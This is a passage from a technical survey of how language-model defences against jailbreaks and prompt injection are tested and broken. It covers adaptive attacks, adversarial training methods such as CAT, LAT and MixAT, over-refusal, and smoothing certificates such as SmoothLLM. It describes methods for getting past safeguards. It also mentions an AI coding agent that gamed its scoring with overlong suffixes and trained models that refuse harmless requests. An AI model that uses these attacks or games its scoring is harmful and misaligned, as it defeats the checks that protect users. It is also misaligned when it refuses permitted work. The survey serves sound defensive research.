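| Separate filter | PIGuard | 0% | 71% (evolutionary) |
| Separate filter | Model Armor | 28% | 90% (evolutionary) |
| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel | – | bypassed in every case (reinforcement learning) |
| Secret knowledge | MELON | 0% | 89% (evolutionary) |

The prompting defences add wording that reminds the model what to obey. Nasr and colleagues concluded that these defences made models no more resistant to attack. But in their tests on GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded in 75% of cases without a defence and in 47% with Spotlighting. They believe a larger search budget would eliminate this difference, although they didn't test this.

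The second group of defences trains models on attacks prepared in advance. Nasr and colleagues link the failure of these defences to earlier work on image classifiers, where training produced meaningful robustness only when the attacks were optimised inside the training loop. The filters failed because many of the successful injections read like routine office notes, and a detector strict enough to catch them would also block ordinary messages. PIGuard resisted the attacks best of the 12 defences, but the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with it running, compared with 74% without it.

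The last two defences depend on something that the attacker isn't supposed to know. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request swapped for a dummy one, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions again. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent's model, the search succeeded in 76% of cases without any information about MELON and in 95% with its full design, so keeping the design secret lowered the success rate by at most 19 percentage points.

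The results for GPT-5 Mini also show how little a static test can reveal. The standard template never worked on the undefended model, so even a defence that did nothing would have scored a perfect 0% attack success rate.

These rates can't be used to rank the defences, because the benchmarks and the attacker's tasks differed. An attack on StruQ only had to make the model print a chosen phrase, while an attack on AgentDojo had to make the agent carry out a harmful action. The results also don't show that every possible defence fails. The team left out defences that settle an agent's actions before it reads any outside data, because attacks on them would fail by design in most of the chosen scenarios.

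### People and automated search

Participants in the contest beat all 40 challenges. Nasr and colleagues compared them with the evolutionary search on 29 scenarios that both had attempted. The search succeeded in 69% of these scenarios, while at least one person succeeded in every one. People as a group also needed fewer queries.

The comparison favours the humans, since up to several hundred people tried each scenario, while the search was run only once and its results varied a lot between runs. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. The contest is good evidence that the search missed some attacks, but weaker evidence that a typical expert beats an automated search.

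The share of contest submissions that succeeded is also a poor measure of a defence. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded against the undefended agent and 23.8% against the one protected by PromptGuard. The filter is unlikely to have helped the attackers. The contest paid for the shortest successful text, so people probably kept submitting shorter versions of texts that already worked.

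### Whether the attacker's costs should count

Nasr and colleagues deliberately put no tight limit on the attacker's computing power. Ehghaghi and colleagues object that real attackers have limited resources. Other branches of computer security measure a system's "work factor", the effort needed to break it, and on this view a defence succeeds if breaking it takes more effort than it is worth. A model that complies on the first attempt gets the same attack success rate as one that complies on the tenth. Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, add that every call to a deployed model gives its operator another chance to notice the attack and step in.

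*The Attacker Moves Second* tests whether defences work, and it assumes a well-equipped attacker, as is conventional in security. Computational difficulty can protect a system, as it does in cryptography, where breaking a system would take more computation than anyone has. But a defence that a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can beat in 24 hours doesn't offer that kind of protection. Athalye and colleagues had earlier made the same argument about images, writing that making an attack take ten seconds instead of one does not make a defence more robust.

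The argument about detection matters less for these particular defences because the attacks needed few queries. The median successful search took 13 queries against the undefended Gemini agent, and the median ranged from 14 to 46 with a defence in place. An operator who suspends accounts after a few suspicious requests might make even 46 queries difficult, so the argument still partly holds for hosted products, but not for a model that attackers can download and run themselves.

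An attacker can also choose the method that needs the least computation, so a defence that increases the computation needed for only one attack achieves little. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared the open model Qwen3-4B with a version given extra safety training. The computation needed to reach 50% success with templates rose only from 21.2 to 24.5 trillion operations. Within its budget, GCG reached 50% success on the safety-trained version but not on the original.

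If evaluators publish attack success as a curve against effort, readers who assume different levels of attacker effort can use the same data. *Fair ASR* (2026) re-tested 11 jailbreak methods, giving each the same number of calls to the target model, and found that their ranking depended on how many calls were allowed. *AdversariaLLM* recommends counting the effort of finding a prompt separately from the effort of sampling replies to it. Nearly all of GCG's effort goes into finding the prompt, while nearly all of Best-of-N's goes into sampling.

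### Stronger attacks and newer models

Gradient search has improved since 2025. In *Claudini* (2026), AI coding agents received more than 30 published attack algorithms and a scoring program, then wrote, tested and revised new algorithms on their own. The agents mostly recombined and tuned existing ideas, but their best algorithms made Meta-SecAlign-70B print a chosen word in all 50 test cases. The best earlier method, after automatic tuning, succeeded in 82%. The agents had not developed any of their algorithms on that model or for prompt injection. *Claudini* proposes attacks of this kind as the minimum that a new defence should withstand. These attacks require access to the model's weights.

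*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested automated jailbreaks on three commercial models, Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Static obfuscation, such as encoding a request or wrapping it in a fixed template, succeeded in at most 0.2% of attempts on the two models tested this way. An adaptive search, in which an attacker model rewrites its prompts based on the replies, succeeded on between 5% and 9% of 7,826 harmful requests, depending on the model. The search allowed at most three rounds of rewriting, so a more persistent attacker would probably succeed more often.

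### A protocol, and the signs of a weak test

Suppose a developer has added a filter to the hotel agent that scores each web page for hidden instructions. The published work supports a test along these lines:

1. Finish the defence and write down the threat model before the final attack begins. If the defence changes afterwards, attack it again.
2. Run every attack on the agent without the filter as well, and measure how many ordinary tasks the agent completes with and without it.
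3. Use static attacks only as a first check. A high success rate settles the matter, but a low one says little.
4. Give the attacker the filter's design and, where possible, its score for each page, and make evading the filter part of the objective.
5. Use at least two different kinds of search, tune them, and run each several times from different starting points.
6. Have people try too, starting with the developers, who know best where the filter is weak. Outsiders should get a full description and an easy way to submit attempts.
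7. Count a case as broken if any of the attacks breaks it, instead of averaging over attacks, and plot the result against the number of attempts and the computation spent.
8. Read the successes, and repeat the search's best results on cases it hasn't encountered.

The last step is there because automated attackers exploit the scoring. In the StruQ test, the attacker learned to raise its score by repeating one string many times, which showed only that language models tend to echo repeated text. One agent in *Claudini* began using suffixes longer than the permitted limit. Its reported loss fell sharply, but its results on new targets didn't improve.

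Athalye and colleagues listed five signs that an attack on an image classifier has got stuck. With some adjustment they apply to text:

- Success doesn't rise with the budget. In the tests by Nasr and colleagues, the evolutionary search usually levelled off after 100 to 200 of its 800 queries. People broke the scenarios that it couldn't, so there the plateau was a fault of the search.
- A single rewritten prompt does better than many rounds of refinement.
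- An attacker with less access does better than one with more. Thermometer encoding gave itself away like this: examples built on a different network cut accuracy to 67%, while the inventors' own full-access attack left it at 80%.
- Random variations of a request succeed where the optimised search fails.
- The attack can't break the undefended model. This replaces the unlimited-change check for images.

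A test that shows none of these signs may still be too weak. After 2018, researchers began to treat the original five signs as a complete test for hidden gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warned in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that some defences hide their gradients without showing the signs.

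## Training a model on adversarial inputs

Training on attacks prepared in advance gave little protection against the adaptive attacks of Nasr and colleagues. Adversarial training for images instead searches for new attacks during training. Doing the same for a language model requires deciding what the attack should aim for and which part of the input it may change. Running GCG from scratch for every training example would take far too long.

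### The objective

The inner attack on an image classifier only has to push the network away from the correct label, but an attack on a language model needs a target, because a reply can differ from the expected refusal and still be harmless. Each training example therefore consists of a forbidden request x, a refusal r and a harmful reply y\*. The inner attack looks for the change δ to the request that makes y\* most likely. The trainer then updates the weights to make r more likely and y\* less likely in response to the changed request.

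Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, proposed this kind of training along with the collection of harmful requests of the same name. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, use the following loss for their method, CAT (continuous adversarial training):

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,r,y^*)}\Big[-a\log p_\theta(r\mid x+\delta^*)+b\log p_\theta(y^*\mid x+\delta^*)\Big]-c\,\mathbb{E}_{(u,v)}\big[\log p_\theta(v\mid u)\big]$$

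$$\delta^*=\arg\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\,\log p_\theta(y^*\mid x+\delta)$$

The term weighted by a, the "toward" term, rewards the refusal, which in CAT is always "Sorry, I can't do that." The term weighted by b, the "away" term, penalises the harmful reply. A model that refused everything would do very well on both, so the last term trains it to give the normal answer v to an ordinary request u. CAT uses seven ordinary examples for every harmful one, and sets a and b to 0.5 and c to 1.

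Because the logarithm of a probability has no lower limit, training can always reduce the away term by making y\* even less likely. In early runs this term dominated, and the models stopped answering harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore set a cut-off for the toward and away terms, past which further improvement hardly lowers the loss.

The methods below differ mainly in Δ, the set of changes that the inner attack may make.

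### Changing tokens or moving their embeddings

GCG takes about 20 minutes to find one attack on a model with 7 billion parameters. R2D2, the method in *HarmBench*, saves time by keeping a pool of 180 attack prompts throughout the run and improving them instead of starting each search from scratch. At each training step, it picks eight prompts, improves each with five GCG steps against the current weights, and then updates the weights. Every 50 steps, it resets a fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied. A run of 500 steps took 16 hours on eight A100 GPUs.

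GCG succeeded on 5.9% of requests against the model trained with R2D2, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the most robust models in the comparison. R2D2 helped less against attacks that don't resemble GCG, such as PAIR, in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request.

CAT applies the method that worked for images to token embeddings. It allows the embedding of each token in the request to move a short distance ε in any direction, and uses ten gradient steps to search for the worst movement. For the open chat model Zephyr-7B, ε is 7.5% of the average size of a token embedding. The resulting vectors match no real token, so nobody could type them, but one attack takes only 20 forward and backward passes through the model, compared with 2,570 in R2D2.

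Xhonneux and colleagues say that their methods need at least 299 times less computation than R2D2 over a whole training run. They assumed that R2D2 ran for 2,000 steps, but Mazeika and colleagues report 500. With 500 steps, the same calculation gives a factor of about 75.

On Zephyr-7B, CAT cut GCG's success rate from 75% to 5% and PAIR's from 87.5% to 10%. It protected Mistral-7B less well, cutting GCG's rate from 87.5% to 17.5% but PAIR's only from 90% to 77.5%.

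A variant called CAPO needs no ordinary examples. It compares the model with a frozen copy of the original, p₀, through the quantity

$$h=\log\frac{p_\theta(r\mid x+\delta^*)}{p_0(r\mid x)}-\log\frac{p_\theta(y^*\mid x+\delta^*)}{p_0(y^*\mid x)}$$

and minimises (h − 1/(2β))². Here h measures how far training has shifted the odds from the harmful reply to the refusal. With β at 0.25, the target for h is 2, which means odds about seven times as favourable to refusal as in the original model. Overshooting the target raises the loss again, so the trainer has no reason to push further. After CAPO, the small model Phi-3-Mini withstood GCG, PAIR and a third attack, AutoDAN, on all 40 test requests, and it still answered 90% of a set of harmless queries.

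An experiment with CAPO also isolated the effect of the inner attack. Training the model Gemma-2B with the same kind of loss but no attack lowered GCG's success rate by 2.5 percentage points, while training with a single attack step per example lowered it by 62.5 points.

### Perturbing hidden activations

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, move the attack further into the network. Their inner attack changes the hidden activations, the vectors that one layer passes to the next. They suspect that ordinary fine-tuning mostly suppresses harmful abilities without removing them. Hidden layers represent text more abstractly than embeddings do, so they hoped that an attack there would reach more of the computation behind a harmful answer. In Llama-2-7B they perturbed layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 at once,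 with a separate limit on the perturbation at each layer, and only at the prompt's token positions.

Sheshadri and colleagues combined this latent adversarial training (LAT) with embedding attacks like those in CAT. On Llama-3-8B, PAIR succeeded in 14.3% of cases and GCG in 3.9% after plain refusal training, compared with 3.3% and 0.9% after the combined training. The score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 63.9% to 61.3%. On Llama-2-7B, the method needed about 1/36 as many GPU-hours as R2D2. The researchers could still jailbreak their model by hand.

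LAT steers every training attack towards one prepared harmful reply, but real jailbreaks also produce role-play, code and answers in other languages. *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) drops the prepared reply. Its inner attack learns a set of directions in which to push the activations of an early layer, choosing ones that cause large shifts in a later layer and differ in their effects. The model then learns to refuse under each of them.

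This mattered most for CodeChameleon, an attack that hides a request in code. On Llama-3-8B, the average harm score of the replies (from 0 to 100) was 22.3 without a defence, 19.2 with LAT and 8.3 with the new method. In a separate experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, training on the 64 most dissimilar of 512 directions worked as well as training on all of them, so variety seems to matter more than the number of directions.

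Circuit breakers also work on hidden activations, but without searching for attacks during training. The trainer remaps the internal states that accompany harmful output so that they lead to refusal. An adaptive attack got past this defence in every case, as described in the previous section.

### Combining kinds of attack

Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025), in *MixAT*, argue that CAT searches too close to the plain request. Their method first rewrites the request and then perturbs the embeddings of the rewritten version. If R(x) is the set of rewrites, the inner attack may reach

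$$\{\,x'+\delta \;:\; x'\in R(x),\ \|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon\,\}$$

The rewrites come from PAP, an attack that rephrases a request using ready-made strategies and takes little compute. In randomly chosen batches, the trainer perturbs the plain requests instead.

The table gives attack success rates on Zephyr-7B for 40 HarmBench requests. "Any attack" counts a request as broken if at least one of seven kinds of attack succeeds, including simply asking. The last column gives the model's score on XSTest, which measures how willing it is to answer harmless requests that look dangerous.

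| Training | GCG | PAP | Human-written jailbreaks | Any attack | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 87.5% | 100% | 100% | 98.8% |
| R2D2 | 0% | 65.0% | 45.0% | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| CAT | 5.0% | 40.0% | 5.0% | 70.0% | 50.8% |
| PAP rewrites only | 55.0% | 2.5% | 57.5% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| MixAT | 12.5% | 0% | 5.0% | 15.0% | 74.0% |
| MixAT with GCG added | 2.5% | 0% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 56.4% |

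Training only on PAP rewrites, with no search against the current weights, made the model robust to PAP but to few very different attacks. R2D2 had the opposite weakness. GCG succeeded on 0% of requests, but PAP, which uses no gradients, succeeded on 65%. When a gradient-free attack succeeds where a gradient-based one fails, it is one sign that the gradient-based attack got stuck, so GCG's failure is weak evidence that R2D2 is robust.

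Results also vary widely between papers. PAIR's success rate against the same released R2D2 model is 7.5% in *MixAT* and 60% in the results table of Xhonneux and colleagues.

A later attack that got past most of this training uses a diffusion language model, which can start from a harmful reply and fill in a request that might have come before it. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) tested this and four other attacks on Llama-3-8B with 100 harmful requests. At least one attack succeeded on 77% of the requests against MixAT with GCG added, 88% against a modified version of CAT, and 94% against both LAT and circuit breakers. The diffusion attack accounted for nearly all of these successes.

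Hu and colleagues distinguish two sources of error. The inner attack addresses the first by finding the worst case near each training prompt. The second is that a few hundred training prompts cover only a small part of the ways people can ask for something. Their method uses the diffusion model to write 1,000 prompts for each of 100 harmful replies, keeps the 16 that work best, and runs CAT's inner attack on each. At least one attack then succeeded on 36% of requests. When the model was trained on the same prompts without the inner attack, the diffusion attack succeeded on only 23% of requests, but Best-of-N still succeeded on 88%. The model needed both a good set of prompts and the inner attack because they protect against different attacks.

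The 36% may make the new method look more robust than it is, because its training prompts come from the same kind of generator as the strongest attack in the test. Against the other four attacks, it did about as well as MixAT. A different kind of attack might reopen the gap.

### Giving hard examples more weight

CAT averages the loss over its harmful examples, so a batch can look fine even when the model does very badly on one of them. WARDEN, which Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, keeps the inner attack and changes only the averaging. Suppose that an adversary may reweight the B examples in a batch to make the average loss as high as possible, provided that the new weights stay within a set distance η of equal weights. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two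 distributions differ, and a small penalty κ discourages large departures. If L_i is the loss on example i, the worst case equals

$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\left\{\lambda\eta+(\lambda+\kappa)\log\left(\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\exp\frac{L_i}{\lambda+\kappa}\right)\right\}$$

and the trainer minimises this log-sum-exp expression in place of the average. Each example then influences the update in proportion to exp(L_i/(λ+κ)). Take two examples with losses of 1 and 3. If λ+κ is 10, the harder one gets 55% of the weight. If λ+κ is 0.5, it gets 98%. One variant of WARDEN learns λ gradually along with the model's weights, and another solves for the best λ at every step.

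The team tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 40 HarmBench requests, using direct requests, human-written jailbreaks, AutoDAN and GCG. On Zephyr-7B, the average attack success rate was 85.63% without a defence, 5% with the released CAT model and 3.88% with the best CAT version of WARDEN. The improvement over CAT comes from one fewer GCG success out of 40, which lowered GCG's rate from 15% to 12.5%, and a small change in the results for human-written jailbreaks.

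On Llama-3-8B, one variant had an average attack success rate of 0% but answered only 65% of 40 harmless queries. The other answered all of them and had an average attack success rate of 4.5%, compared with 6.25% for the team's own CAT run. The most convincing gain came from adding WARDEN to CAPO on Mistral-7B, which lowered the average from 44.1% to 20.6% while the model still answered 95% of the harmless queries. On Zephyr-7B, the same combination roughly halved the success rate, but the model then answered fewer than half of the harmless queries.

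Zhang and colleagues' choice of attacks probably also favours these models, because they did not use PAP, PAIR or a related method called TAP. In *MixAT*, these three attacks worked best against the released CAT model on Zephyr-7B.

### Why the protection might carry over to real tokens

It isn't obvious that training on slightly shifted embeddings should protect a model against attacks made of real text. Swapping one token for another usually moves the embedding much further than CAT allows. GCG also adds new tokens, whereas CAT only shifts the embeddings of tokens already in the request.

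Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, analyse a much simpler model. Its prompt contains N worked examples of an unknown linear rule, followed by a query, and the model has to predict the query's answer. The model has an embedding matrix W and one layer of linear attention, a simplified form of the mechanism that lets a language model combine information from different tokens. During training, the attacker may move the embedding of every example by up to ε. In the test, the attacker instead changes the last M examples themselves, by up to ρ each. The expected error R under this attack satisfies

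$$R\le O\!\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\sum_i\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\epsilon^4}\right)+O(1)$$

where the σ_i are the singular values of W, which measure how strongly it stretches inputs in different directions. For a given W, a larger ε in training lowers the limit on the error when the attacker changes the inputs themselves.

The result holds for a simplified problem, in which Fu and Wang replace the training loss with an upper bound that is easier to solve, assume particular starting weights, and require the embedding to have no more dimensions than the input. The second term doesn't shrink as ε grows. In their formula for the trained model, a very large ε drives every prediction towards zero when W is fixed. Such a model resists the attack because its predictions barely depend on the examples, much as a chatbot can resist jailbreaks by refusing every request.

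The bound suggests that singular values should be neither very large nor very small, so Fu and Wang added a penalty on their variance to CAT. On Llama-2-7B, GCG's success rate fell from 23.6% to 15.6% with little loss in the quality of ordinary answers. On Vicuna-7B, attacks succeeded somewhat more often, but answer quality improved greatly. These results only weakly support the theory, because the new version also cut the weight on the safety loss to a fifth of its value in CAT, which could by itself explain the better answers. Varying the penalty's strength fivefold had little consistent effect.

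Fu, Ding and Wang (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, use the same kind of simplified model to ask how long the suffixes in training need to be. Their bound on the error grows with

$$\frac{\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}}{M_{\text{train}}}$$

where the two M's are the lengths of the attacker's suffix and of the suffixes used in training. To keep the ratio constant when the attacker's suffix becomes four times as long, the trainer only has to double the length used in training. In experiments on real language models, the jailbreak success rate rose with this ratio. That is good news for the cost of token search during training, since short suffixes are cheaper to optimise. It doesn't cover attacks that rephrase the whole request, which is where CAT and R2D2 did worst.

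### Refusing too much

A model can score well against every attack by refusing more requests of all kinds, including harmless ones, and common ability tests often miss this. These tests usually omit the chat template, the formatting that marks a user's message, while safety tests include it. Xhonneux and colleagues found that R2D2 refused "Tell me a story" but would tell one if the user asked politely. Likewise, it refused harmful requests phrased as commands but complied with polite ones. The model had apparently learned to refuse commands, because the harmful requests in its training data were nearly all commands. It answered only 42.5% of 40 harmless commands, yet its MMLU score was slightly higher than that of ordinary Zephyr-7B.

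Simple harmless queries can also be too easy to reveal wrongful refusals. OR-Bench contains harmless requests that closely resemble harmful ones. Chen and colleagues report that Llama-3-8B wrongly refused 10% of them before any adversarial training, 38% after LAT and 20% after their own method. On Mistral-7B the rate stayed at or below 5%, so the effect of adversarial training on wrongful refusals depends heavily on the model.

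Answers can get worse even when the model doesn't refuse. Fu and Wang had another language model compare Mistral-7B's answers to ordinary instructions with those of an older OpenAI model. Mistral-7B won 91% of the comparisons before CAT and 16% afterwards. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, an earlier version of Mistral-7B answered every harmless query after CAT and lost less than two points on each multiple-choice exam. The two teams trained different versions with different settings, but the contrast suggests that exams and simple queries can miss most of the damage. To compare two training methods fairly, researchers should adjust them until the models answer the same share of harmless requests before comparing attack success rates.

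### Larger models and longer reasoning

Most of these experiments used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Mazeika and colleagues compared models of 7 to 70 billion parameters within six families and found no link between size and robustness. Robustness differed widely between families, which suggests that it depends on training data and methods.

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie et al., 2025) found that larger models are not consistently more robust without explicit safety training. During adversarial training, larger models learned from fewer adversarial examples, but each example required so much more computation that they used computation less efficiently overall. In all the models studied, attackers gained more from extra computation than defenders gained from spending it on adversarial training. The trends leave open the possibility that defenders will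 eventually have the advantage with much larger models.

A developer can also use more computation when the model answers. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini with longer reasoning before each reply and no adversarial training for the tasks. As reasoning grew longer, the attack success rate fell towards zero in many tests, with important exceptions. The paper also explores attacks on the reasoning itself. Longer reasoning does not guarantee protection against a better attacker, since Gray Swan's stronger attacker succeeded in most of the computer-use cases against Claude Opus 4.5 with extended thinking on.

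## Random smoothing and provable guarantees

The success rates in the previous sections come from attacks that somebody tried, and a better attack could raise any of them. A certificate is a proof that no attack within a stated bound, including one not yet invented, can change a stated property of the output. For large image classifiers, certificates usually come from randomised smoothing. Several teams have adapted smoothing to language models, but some of the results they call certificates prove much less than those for image classifiers.

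### The theorem for image classifiers

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any classifier f and build a smoothed classifier g around it. To classify a picture x, g adds random Gaussian noise z to the pixel values and returns the class that f is most likely to give the noisy copy:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_{c}\;\Pr[f(x+z)=c],\qquad z\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

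Here σ sets the strength of the noise. Suppose f gives the top class to a noisy copy with probability at least p_A, and any other class with probability at most p_B. Then g returns the same class for every picture whose Euclidean distance from x is less than

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the two Φ⁻¹ terms are 1.28 and −1.28, so R is 0.64. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker could use up that distance by changing 100 of them by about 16/255 each.

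The proof works because moving the picture by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ, and the old and new clouds overlap heavily if δ is small compared with σ. Cohen and colleagues ask which classifier, out of all those that fit the measured probabilities, would lose the most votes from the move. With two classes, it is one whose decision boundary is flat and at right angles to δ. That classifier still gives the top class a probability of

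$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Since even the worst case keeps its majority, f must keep it too, and the proof needs no assumption about how f works.

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it from 100,000 noisy copies of each picture, which leaves at most a 0.1% chance that the reported radius is wrong. This took 110 seconds per picture on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They certified correct answers for 49% of the pictures at a radius of 0.5 and for 12% at a radius of 3. The larger radius needed stronger noise, which reduced accuracy on unattacked pictures from 67% to 44%.

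### What has to change for text

Smoothing methods for text cannot add numerical noise to words, so they randomly replace characters, delete tokens, or mask tokens (hide them from the model).

The voting step also has to change for generated text. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* that treating every reply as its own class would make smoothing useless, because the number of possible replies is astronomical. Instead, a judge first labels each reply, usually as harmful or harmless, and the system counts the labels. The certificate then applies only to the label, so the wording can still change.

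For images, the certificate covers a region around a clean picture. The equivalent for jailbreaks would start from a plainly worded forbidden request that the model refuses, and prove that the model also refuses every version within r edits. It would be useful only if r were fairly large, because GCG adds 20 tokens to the request, and an attacker who rewrites the request as fiction may replace nearly all of it.

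### SmoothLLM

The best-known smoothing defence for language models is *SmoothLLM*. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) noticed that changing a tenth of the characters in a GCG suffix at random usually stops it working. Their defence makes N copies of the prompt, randomly changes q% of the characters in each, and runs the model on all of them. If a judge finds more than half of the replies harmful, the system returns a harmful one. Otherwise it returns a harmless one.

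Without the defence, GCG succeeded on 98% of requests against Vicuna and on about half against Llama 2. Using two copies of the request with 10% of the characters changed reduced these rates to 13.9% and 3.1%. With more than six copies and random character replacements, both fell below 1%. The defence only halved the success rate of PAIR, which rewrites the whole request, on Vicuna and GPT-4.

The noise also damages ordinary prompts. With 20 copies and 5% of the characters changed, Llama 2's accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. With heavier noise, the model often replied that the question was a series of unrelated words, and some judges counted that reply as a successful jailbreak. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) replaces the character noise with rewrites that preserve the prompt's meaning.

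Robey and colleagues also derive a certificate, under an assumption about the attack. They call a suffix k-unstable if it always fails once k or more of its characters have changed, and always works otherwise. The rest is counting. Suppose the prompt has m characters, the suffix has m_S of them, and the defence changes M characters in each copy. The number X of changes that land in the suffix then follows the hypergeometric distribution:

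$$\Pr[X=i]=\binom{m_S}{i}\binom{m-m_S}{M-i}\bigg/\binom{m}{M}$$

If α is the probability that a single copy gets a harmless reply, then α = Pr[X ≥ k], ignoring the small chance that a random replacement is the same as the original character. The vote succeeds if no more than half of the N copies get harmful replies. Writing j for the number of harmful replies,

$$\Pr[\text{defence succeeds}]=\sum_{j=0}^{\lfloor N/2\rfloor}\binom{N}{j}(1-\alpha)^{j}\,\alpha^{N-j}$$

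### When attacks fade gradually

In November 2025, Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, reported that real attacks don't have a sharp threshold. They changed more and more characters in attack prompts and measured how often the attacks still worked. The success rate fell steeply at first and then levelled off above zero. For GCG on Llama 2 with random replacements, the fitted curve after i changes is

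$$\text{success rate}(i)\approx 0.292\,e^{-0.376\,i}+0.013$$

According to this curve, about 4.4% of attacks survive six changes, and the rate never falls below 1.3%.

The revised certificate therefore assumes only that, once at least k characters of the suffix have changed, the attack succeeds with probability at most ε. The bound for a single copy becomes

$$\alpha\ge(1-\varepsilon)\Pr[X\ge k]$$

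If a 240-character prompt ends in a 100-character suffix and the defence changes 24 characters in each copy, an average of ten changes land in the suffix, and at least six do with probability 0.978. With k = 6 and ε = 0.05, α is at least 0.95 × 0.978 = 0.929. This bound is cautious because it treats every copy with fewer than six changes in the suffix as a successful attack. With ten copies, and ties counted as successes for the defence, the vote succeeds with probability of about 0.99998, failing about once in 48,000 prompts. Kumarappan and Mehrotra were aiming for 95%, which two copies would reach on the same assumptions.

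The second figure is much less secure than the first. The formula for the vote requires every suffix to have the same small chance of surviving the noise, but the 5% comes from a curve averaged over many attack prompts. Suppose instead that one suffix in twenty survives any amount of noise and the others never survive six changes. The average is still 5%, but the robust suffix survives in all ten copies, so the defence succeeds on about 95% of attacks however many copies it makes. The same problem arose with repeated attempts on benchmark cases of unequal difficulty.

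### A guarantee about measured attacks

Cohen and colleagues measure how the classifier behaves on noisy copies of one picture, and their theorem covers every attack on that picture within the certified radius. In SmoothLLM's certificates, k and ε describe the attack, so the defender has to estimate them from existing attacks, and a new kind of attack has its own values. For example, Kumarappan and Mehrotra found that as more characters are changed, PAIR's success rate falls more slowly than GCG's and levels off higher.

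An attacker who knows about the defence could also search for a suffix that still works after the noise is added, much as Athalye and colleagues averaged over random transformations of an image. Kumarappan and Mehrotra assume that the attacker doesn't do this. Robey and colleagues tried an adaptive attack, running GCG against a differentiable stand-in that adds noise to tokens instead of characters. They then used the resulting suffixes on the real defence, where they worked no better than ordinary ones. This could be because the defence is strong or, equally, because the stand-in approximated it poorly.

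Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, scramble each copy and then repair it, for example by correcting the spelling or paraphrasing, so that the model sees normal text again. They prove that a vote of this kind fails with probability at most ε if

$$\alpha\ge\frac12+\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\log\frac1\varepsilon}$$

For ten copies and a 5% failure rate, the bound requires α to be at least 0.887. The bound is described in the paper as tight, but the binomial formula above shows that about 0.70 is enough. α is a rate measured on known attacks, so the guarantee in the title covers the arithmetic of the vote but not how the model will respond to a new attack.

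### Showing the model a random part of the prompt

If the noise hides tokens, a proof can cover every small edit to a text. In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) always show the model the system prompt and the formatting, but only k randomly chosen tokens of the n in the user's text. They repeat this many times and take a vote on whether to refuse. They also train the model on partly hidden prompts, just as Cohen and colleagues train their classifier on noisy images.

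Suppose an attacker replaces r of the n tokens. A random selection misses all of them with probability

$$\rho=\binom{n-r}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

and the model then sees exactly what it would have seen without the attack. In the remaining cases, the proof assumes the worst. The attack can therefore take at most 1 − ρ from the leading label's share of the vote and add at most 1 − ρ to the other label's share, so the decision is safe if

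$$p_A-p_B>2(1-\rho)$$

Cheng and colleagues derive this condition in their proof, but their theorem and algorithm use 1 − 2ρ on the right-hand side, which is smaller by one. The mistake invalidates the reported certificates. In their preferred setting, the model receives 70% of the tokens. A single changed token then gives ρ = 0.3, so the lead would have to exceed 1.4, but no lead can exceed 1. Intuitively, if one planted token makes the model comply whenever it is visible, the attacker will win the vote because the token will be visible in 70% of the samples.

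The table compares the radii that Cheng and colleagues report for Llama-3-8B with the largest radii that the condition in their proof could allow, even if every sample gave the same answer.

| Tokens shown to the model | Reported median radius | Most changed tokens the proof allows | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28 | 6 | 34.2% |
| 20% | 24 | 3 | 48.6% |
| 30% | 21 | 1 | 56.1% |
| 50% | 15 | 0 | 65.8% |
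| 70% | 8 | 0 | 67.9% |

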